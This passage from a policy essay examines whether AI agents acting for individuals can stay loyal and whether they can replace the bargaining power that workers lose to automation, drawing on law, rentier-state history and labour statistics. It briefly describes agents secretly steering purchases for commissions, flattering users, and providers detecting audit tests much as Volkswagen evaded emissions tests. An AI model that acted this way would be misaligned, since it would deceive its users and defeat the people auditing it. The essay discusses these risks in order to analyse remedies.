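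Kapoor and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, that earlier attempts to break the platforms' hold on the internet often failed, and that the companies that build advocates will want profits too. The last problem is the hardest, because advertisers would pay a small company a great deal for access to a loyal agent that a million users trust.

### Honest advertising without a duty of loyalty

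American law protects Marta better against a provider's false claims than against its disloyalty. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called the world's first robot lawyer. According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether its software performed as well as a human lawyer. In February 2025 the FTC finalised an order that required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. The order also barred the company from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

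The same approach might work against a provider that advertised an agent as "working only for you" while taking commissions from shops. But a provider that promised nothing about loyalty would not have lied.

Lawyers and trustees have a fiduciary duty, which means they must put the client's interests ahead of their own. *Consumer Agents* explains why most people who help consumers have no such duty. In the Depression era, Congress guaranteed unions access to workers and imposed higher duties on investment advisers. But when it gave the FTC power over unfair and deceptive practices in 1938, it considered only buyers and sellers, because almost nobody acted on shoppers' behalf. The article suggests imposing a fiduciary duty on some consumer agents, since people may trust them too much or be unable to judge how well they perform.

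The Perplexity ruling makes it fairly clear that the provider would have to bear that duty, because an agent can't owe anyone loyalty if it is a tool. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for its agent's actions, for instance if the agent harmed someone's interests through carelessness.

A fiduciary duty would clearly rule out secret commissions. It would be less useful against values set in training, and could increase their influence. A duty to act in Marta's *best interests* might push providers to build trustees, which rely more on the model's judgement when voting than delegates that do what she asks. A safer rule would forbid conflicts of interest and let her decide what her interests are.

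### Would users leave a disloyal agent?

Krier relies mainly on competition, arguing that users will switch if their agent serves someone else. This works only for faults that people can see, such as missed appointments or an agent that buys the wrong size. Suppose Marta's future subscriptions are worth $300 to her provider, and secretly steering her purchases would earn it an extra $4 this month. Steering is profitable unless it creates at least a 4/300 chance, about 1.3%, that she notices and leaves. If she needs 178 purchases to detect an overcharge, the chance in any one month is probably smaller than that. Even if she did notice, she might accept losing a few dollars rather than teach a new delegate everything again.

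Competition can also reward delegates for flattery. Stocker and Lehr remark that a good agent should give useful advice and not flatter its user. Marta would rather hear that she deserves a lower rent than that her rent is fair, and she may choose her delegate accordingly.

Audits could supply the information that competition needs. An auditor could create fictional customers and give their delegates pairs of offers that are identical except that only one seller pays the provider a commission. If the delegates favoured that seller, the commission would be the likely cause. For ballots, the auditor could reword measures without changing their effect and count how many recommendations changed. Stocker and Lehr argue that governance of any kind will depend on measurements like these. Providers might learn to detect the tests, as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests, so auditors would also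 need records from real users who agreed to share them.

Open-weight models make some audits easier, because anyone can run the same model thousands of times and nobody can secretly alter a downloaded copy. They also end the provider's ongoing control over that copy. But the model keeps the values it got from training, and outsiders may still tune their wording to a popular model, which open weights would let them test in private as often as they liked.

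A public provider would not need commissions, but it would have its own interests. Marta could reasonably trust a city-run delegate to argue with her landlord, but she would have less reason to trust it on a measure that the mayor's career depended on. It is safer for the government to pay for computing power and let people choose their delegates, as with Krier's vouchers.

None of these remedies replaces a right of access, since even a delegate that passes every audit is useless if shops can turn it away. But a right of access for all agents would help Muse as much as it would help any agent advocate. Regulators could instead limit the right to agents that identify themselves and have passed a loyalty audit, which would also address Amazon's complaint about anonymous software. Whoever certified the agents would then have much power over which delegates people could use, and the platforms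 would have a strong incentive to influence certification.

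## Can delegates replace the leverage of labour?

Even if Marta's delegate is loyal and every shop, landlord and employer has to deal with it, it can bargain only with what she can offer or refuse. For most people, that is mainly their work. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays about what happens to ordinary people once AI can do their jobs, calls labour most people's "main lever of power".

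### Why employers and states need people

When the mechanics at a bicycle repair shop strike, the shop stops making money, so the owner has a reason to pay them more. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states also depend on people, as workers who run the economy and pay taxes, officials who administer the laws, and soldiers who defend the state. This need helps explain why states set up schools for every child, since a modern economy required educated workers, and why they extended the vote, since a mass army required soldiers with some reason to fight.

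Citizens hold much of this power without organising. Tax offices count on most people paying without a visit from the police. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders, and those officers may have relatives among the protesters. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this everyday dependence on citizens does more than elections to keep governments working for them, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it. A delegate can help its principal vote, strike or boycott, but it can't make a government depend on her.

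### What changes when AI can do the work

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition pushes companies to replace workers, because a company that keeps people in jobs AI does better or more cheaply loses business to one that doesn't. As companies replace workers, less money reaches households as wages and more goes to whoever owns the AI. Governments come to rely on taxing AI profits, so they gain less from educating people and risk less by ignoring them. Automated security forces would also be less likely than human ones to refuse an order. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profit lobbying against limits on it.

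Drago and Laine add that AI would strengthen people with money as well as weaken workers. Today a rich investor often can't simply buy the results he wants, because talented people are rare, hard to recognise, and frequently more interested in their own projects than in his. With enough computers, he could run as many copies of a talented AI as he liked and choose what they worked on.

They expect companies to automate office work from the bottom up, first by no longer hiring juniors, which is easier than firing anyone, and then by cutting more senior jobs as the software improves. Regulation, unions and doubtful managers could slow this down. Robots are further behind than office software, so a bicycle mechanic like Marta probably has more time than a junior accountant.

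Some jobs may last because customers want a person to do them. For example, most parents would probably prefer a human teacher. Drago and Laine reply that a government that no longer profits from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools. But parents also vote, so their argument holds only if votes lose leverage along with labour.

*Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts assume that AI will keep improving without interruption, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out. That assumption has held up well so far. Marta's position could also worsen long before AI can do everything, since the shop only has to be able to manage tolerably without her.

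### What oil states suggest

Drago and Laine compare the future they fear with rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing what their citizens produce. Such countries tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. One explanation is that a government with oil money doesn't need productive taxpayers, so it has little reason to build schools.

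Yet oil states differ greatly in how much they share with their citizens. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000. Both had been very poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat ruled each of them for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think that rulers of oil states decide how much to share by judging what threatens their rule. Oman's sultan took power in 1970 during an armed rebellion, which gave him a reason to be generous. People whose work a ruler doesn't need may therefore still get something from him if they can threaten his rule, but AI surveillance could take away that leverage as well.

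Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. The state now gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a public fund. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries with fairly strong democracies did not. This is encouraging for today's democracies. But Norway still gets most of its revenue from other sources, and it needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army. Its example doesn't show whether a democracy would survive if the state needed hardly anyone's work.

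Some researchers doubt that oil harms democracy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own past instead of with one another, and found that relying on oil or minerals did not promote dictatorship in the long run. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm does appear from about 1980, after governments had taken over oil income that used to go to foreign companies. If they are right, the harm depends heavily on who collects the money. Private companies currently collect the profits from AI and governments only tax them, so the comparison with an oil state is weaker. But private ownership hardly makes the companies more dependent on ordinary workers.

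Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because it could replace soldiers and officials too, and because it won't run out. The evidence on oil supports only the weaker claim that a state can neglect its people when it doesn't need their work. Whether it does depends on its institutions and on how else its people can put pressure on it.

### Bargaining over a job that matters less

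In the earlier wage example, Marta brought the shop $10,000 a month and got $4,000 of it. Their monthly fallbacks without a deal were $2,000 for her and $4,000 for the shop.

Now suppose a repair machine raises the shop's fallback from 40 to 75. The surplus shrinks to 100 − 20 − 75 = 5, and her wage becomes

20 + 0.5 × 5 = 22.5,

or $2,250 a month instead of $4,000. Kulveit expects the shop to have the stronger agent, but suppose Marta has an excellent one that raises β, her bargaining skill, from 0.5 to 0.8. She then gets 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 24, which is another $150 a month. Before the machine arrived, the same improvement would have been worth $1,200. Even perfect bargaining would get her only $2,500.

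Before the machine, the delegate could also raise her pay by finding her a better offer. But competing shops can buy the machine too, so the $4,000 offers disappear. If her part-time alternative also falls to 10, her wage drops to 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 17.5, because both the shop and other employers now need her less.

A strike doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the shop has ten mechanics like Marta. Before the machine, it could replace any one of them with a temporary worker, but the town didn't have ten temporary mechanics. If all ten struck together, the shop's fallback might fall from 40 per mechanic to 10. Each would then get 20 + 0.5 × 70 = 55, provided all ten could still earn 20 elsewhere. With machines, the shop's fallback is 75 per mechanic whether one leaves or all ten do, so the wage stays at 22.5 however quickly delegates organise the strike.

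The mechanics need an ally whom the shop can't replace. If the technicians who maintain the machines joined the mechanics and the shop's fallback fell to 30, each mechanic's wage would rise to 45. Persuading such allies is harder than finding them, because the technicians could use their strong position to get a raise for themselves, and labour law doesn't always let one group strike on behalf of another.

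### Signs of change in the labour market

So far, the American figures look more like a hiring slowdown than mass replacement. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs. It would have 33.4 million if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019, so about 1.5 million, or 4.5%, are missing. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say companies never hired these people, rather than laying them off, which is how Drago and Laine expected automation to begin.

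The researchers warn that AI may not explain the whole gap. Interest rates rose, and companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. The timing is another reason for caution, because April 2023 was only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have replaced anyone with it. The size of the gap also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued.

Comparing industries gives stronger evidence. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. In the economy as a whole, the share hardly changed. Other differences between industries may partly explain this gap, since software companies use a lot of AI but also hired heavily during the pandemic. The Burning Glass Institute adds that AI is opening new routes between jobs for people who can reach them.

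New graduates have had the hardest time. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reports that for some graduates, especially in computer science, the job market is as tough as in a major recession.

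Elsewhere, the evidence that AI is displacing workers is weaker. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in February that job creation had been near zero over the previous year, but that the labour force had hardly grown either (Barr, 2026, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*). The weak job creation may partly reflect a lack of new workers. In November he said that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far and that there was some evidence of it adding jobs, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026).

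Workers' share of income has fallen more clearly. Reuters puts it between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century. By the second quarter of 2026 it had fallen to a record low of 52.8% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). A different measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6% in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half.

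But most of the decline came before language models. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the first measure peaked at 66.2% in 1960 and has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) lists factory robots, weaker unions and outsourcing among the causes, and estimates that a return to the 1980 share would give employed Americans an average of $12,000 more a year. AI could also lower labour's share without replacing anybody, if AI companies' profits grew faster than wages.

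The Economic Policy Institute (EPI 2026), a think tank that has long argued that politics affects wages more than technology does, concludes from this history that AI threatens workers because they have too little power in the labour market, and that the best AI policy is to strengthen their bargaining position. In Marta's case, this is good advice while the shop's fallback is 40 and there is a large surplus to bargain over, but much less useful once the fallback is 75.

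A hiring slowdown can also weaken the bargaining position of people who still have jobs. In an essay quoted by Irwin and Brown, Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, argues that workers in tight job markets are more likely to have several offers and can demand better pay. When companies stop hiring, those offers disappear, so wages can suffer even if nobody is fired.

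### What people could still refuse or claim

Marta would keep her vote if she lost her job, and politicians still have reason to care about it. Reuters attributes the result of November's midterm elections partly to a backlash against the AI build-out. A delegate could tell Marta how her representative voted on automation and help thousands of people in her position agree on what to ask for, but it can't make a government accept an election result. Kulveit and colleagues fear that elections could continue while mattering less, because a government that needs neither people's taxes nor their military service loses less by ignoring them.

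**Purchases** are a more fragile source of leverage. Consumer spending makes up roughly 70% of the American economy, so companies have good reason to fear a boycott, and delegates could easily organise one by moving a million people's orders to a competitor on the same day. But most people's spending comes from their wages, so their power as customers shrinks when their wages fall. Suppose Marta needs $2,000 a month for rent and food. If her monthly income falls by 44%, from $4,000 to $2,250, the money she can withhold or spend where she likes falls by almost 90%, from $2,000 to $250.

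Marta produces **data** whether or not she works, and a delegate could refuse to share it, or pool it with other people's and sell access. But its value to advertisers depends on what she might buy, so that value falls with her income. Records of how she repairs bicycles are useful for training the machine that may replace her. As with a strike, she can bargain over them only while the machine's makers still need them, and even then thousands of other mechanics could supply something similar. Her employer may also already own the records. The delegate should probably secure a continuing payment for each use before it hands anything over.

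**Shares** pay their owner whether or not anyone needs her work. A delegate could help Marta invest and vote her shares, but it can't give her the money to buy them. People whose wages fall may also have to sell the shares they own. Marta's pay fell by $1,750 a month, or $21,000 a year. At a return of 4%, she would need $525,000 in shares to replace it. Norway's fund, at $300,000 per person, would yield $12,000 a year each at the same return. Dividends would let her hold out for longer, but they wouldn't raise her wage in the bargaining formula, because she receives them whether or not she takes the job.

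That leaves **legal rights**, which a delegate can help people claim even if they have no bargaining power. But rights that come with a job protect workers less when employers need them less. Once the shop can clear 75 without Marta, it gains nothing by paying her more than $2,500 a month, so she would lose her job if the minimum wage were higher than that. Before the machine, the limit was $6,000. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that employers must pay social security contributions and meet safety standards for people, while AI has few equivalent costs.

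A right to an income from the state avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on having a job. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that when people live on what the state distributes, the state gains leverage over them. It can threaten to stop payments they can't live without. Marta's delegate could appeal against a decision to stop hers, but the value of the appeal would depend on how independent the courts were.

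### Winning lasting rights while labour still counts

Supporters of delegates can fairly reply that labour still gives people leverage today. If delegates made it easier to organise now, workers and voters could use that leverage to win things that would outlast it, such as a share of AI profits or a constitutional right to an income. Drago and Laine don't think the curse is inevitable, and one of the remedies they propose is AI that answers to individual users.

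Higher wages alone would not be enough. Suppose the ten mechanics strike five years before the machine arrives and raise their pay from 40 to 55. Each gains $1,500 a month. If they save all of it, each has $90,000 after five years. At 4%, that pays $300 a month, while the machine will cost each of them $1,750 a month.

They would do better to demand a share of what the machine will earn. A contract that gave each mechanic a fifth of the 75 would pay $1,500 a month for as long as the shop honoured it. But a new shop across the street could buy the same machine, owe nothing to former mechanics, and charge less for repairs. The contract might then bankrupt the first shop. A tax on every company that uses such machines would avoid this, but it would require a law, so the mechanics would have to use their leverage at work to win votes in parliament.

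Voters have done something like this before. In 1976, the year before oil began to flow through the state's new pipeline, Alaskans amended their constitution to put part of the oil income into a permanent fund. The fund has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. Norway's fund and the study by Masi and Ricciuti also suggest that institutions built before the money arrives can last.

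The plan assumes that delegates will become good at organising people before AI becomes good at replacing them. This is doubtful for office workers, because a model that can understand a contract, plan a campaign and negotiate with an employer can probably also do much of an office job. Delegates may have more time to organise manual workers before AI can replace them.

It also assumes that people will act before they feel the loss. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection in which wages rise at first, as automation makes the remaining workers more productive, and then collapse before machines can do everything. If that happened, Marta might be earning more than ever in the last years when a strike could still work, and she would have little reason to risk her job for a right she didn't yet need. A delegate could warn her, but she would have to believe a forecast that her own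 pay seemed to contradict. Drago and Laine are also discouraged by the history *The Great Leveler*, which concludes that large reductions in inequality have come from wars, revolutions, collapsing states and plagues, and almost never from deliberate policy. Those reductions involved wealth that people already held, so they are weaker evidence against sharing a new source of wealth before anyone has got used to keeping it.

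Finally, the rights have to hold after the people who won them have lost their leverage. The coal miners in the earlier example refused ten years of payments because they foresaw this problem. Alaska's constitution protects the money in the fund, which the state has left there, but not the dividend. In 2016, when oil revenue was low, the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.
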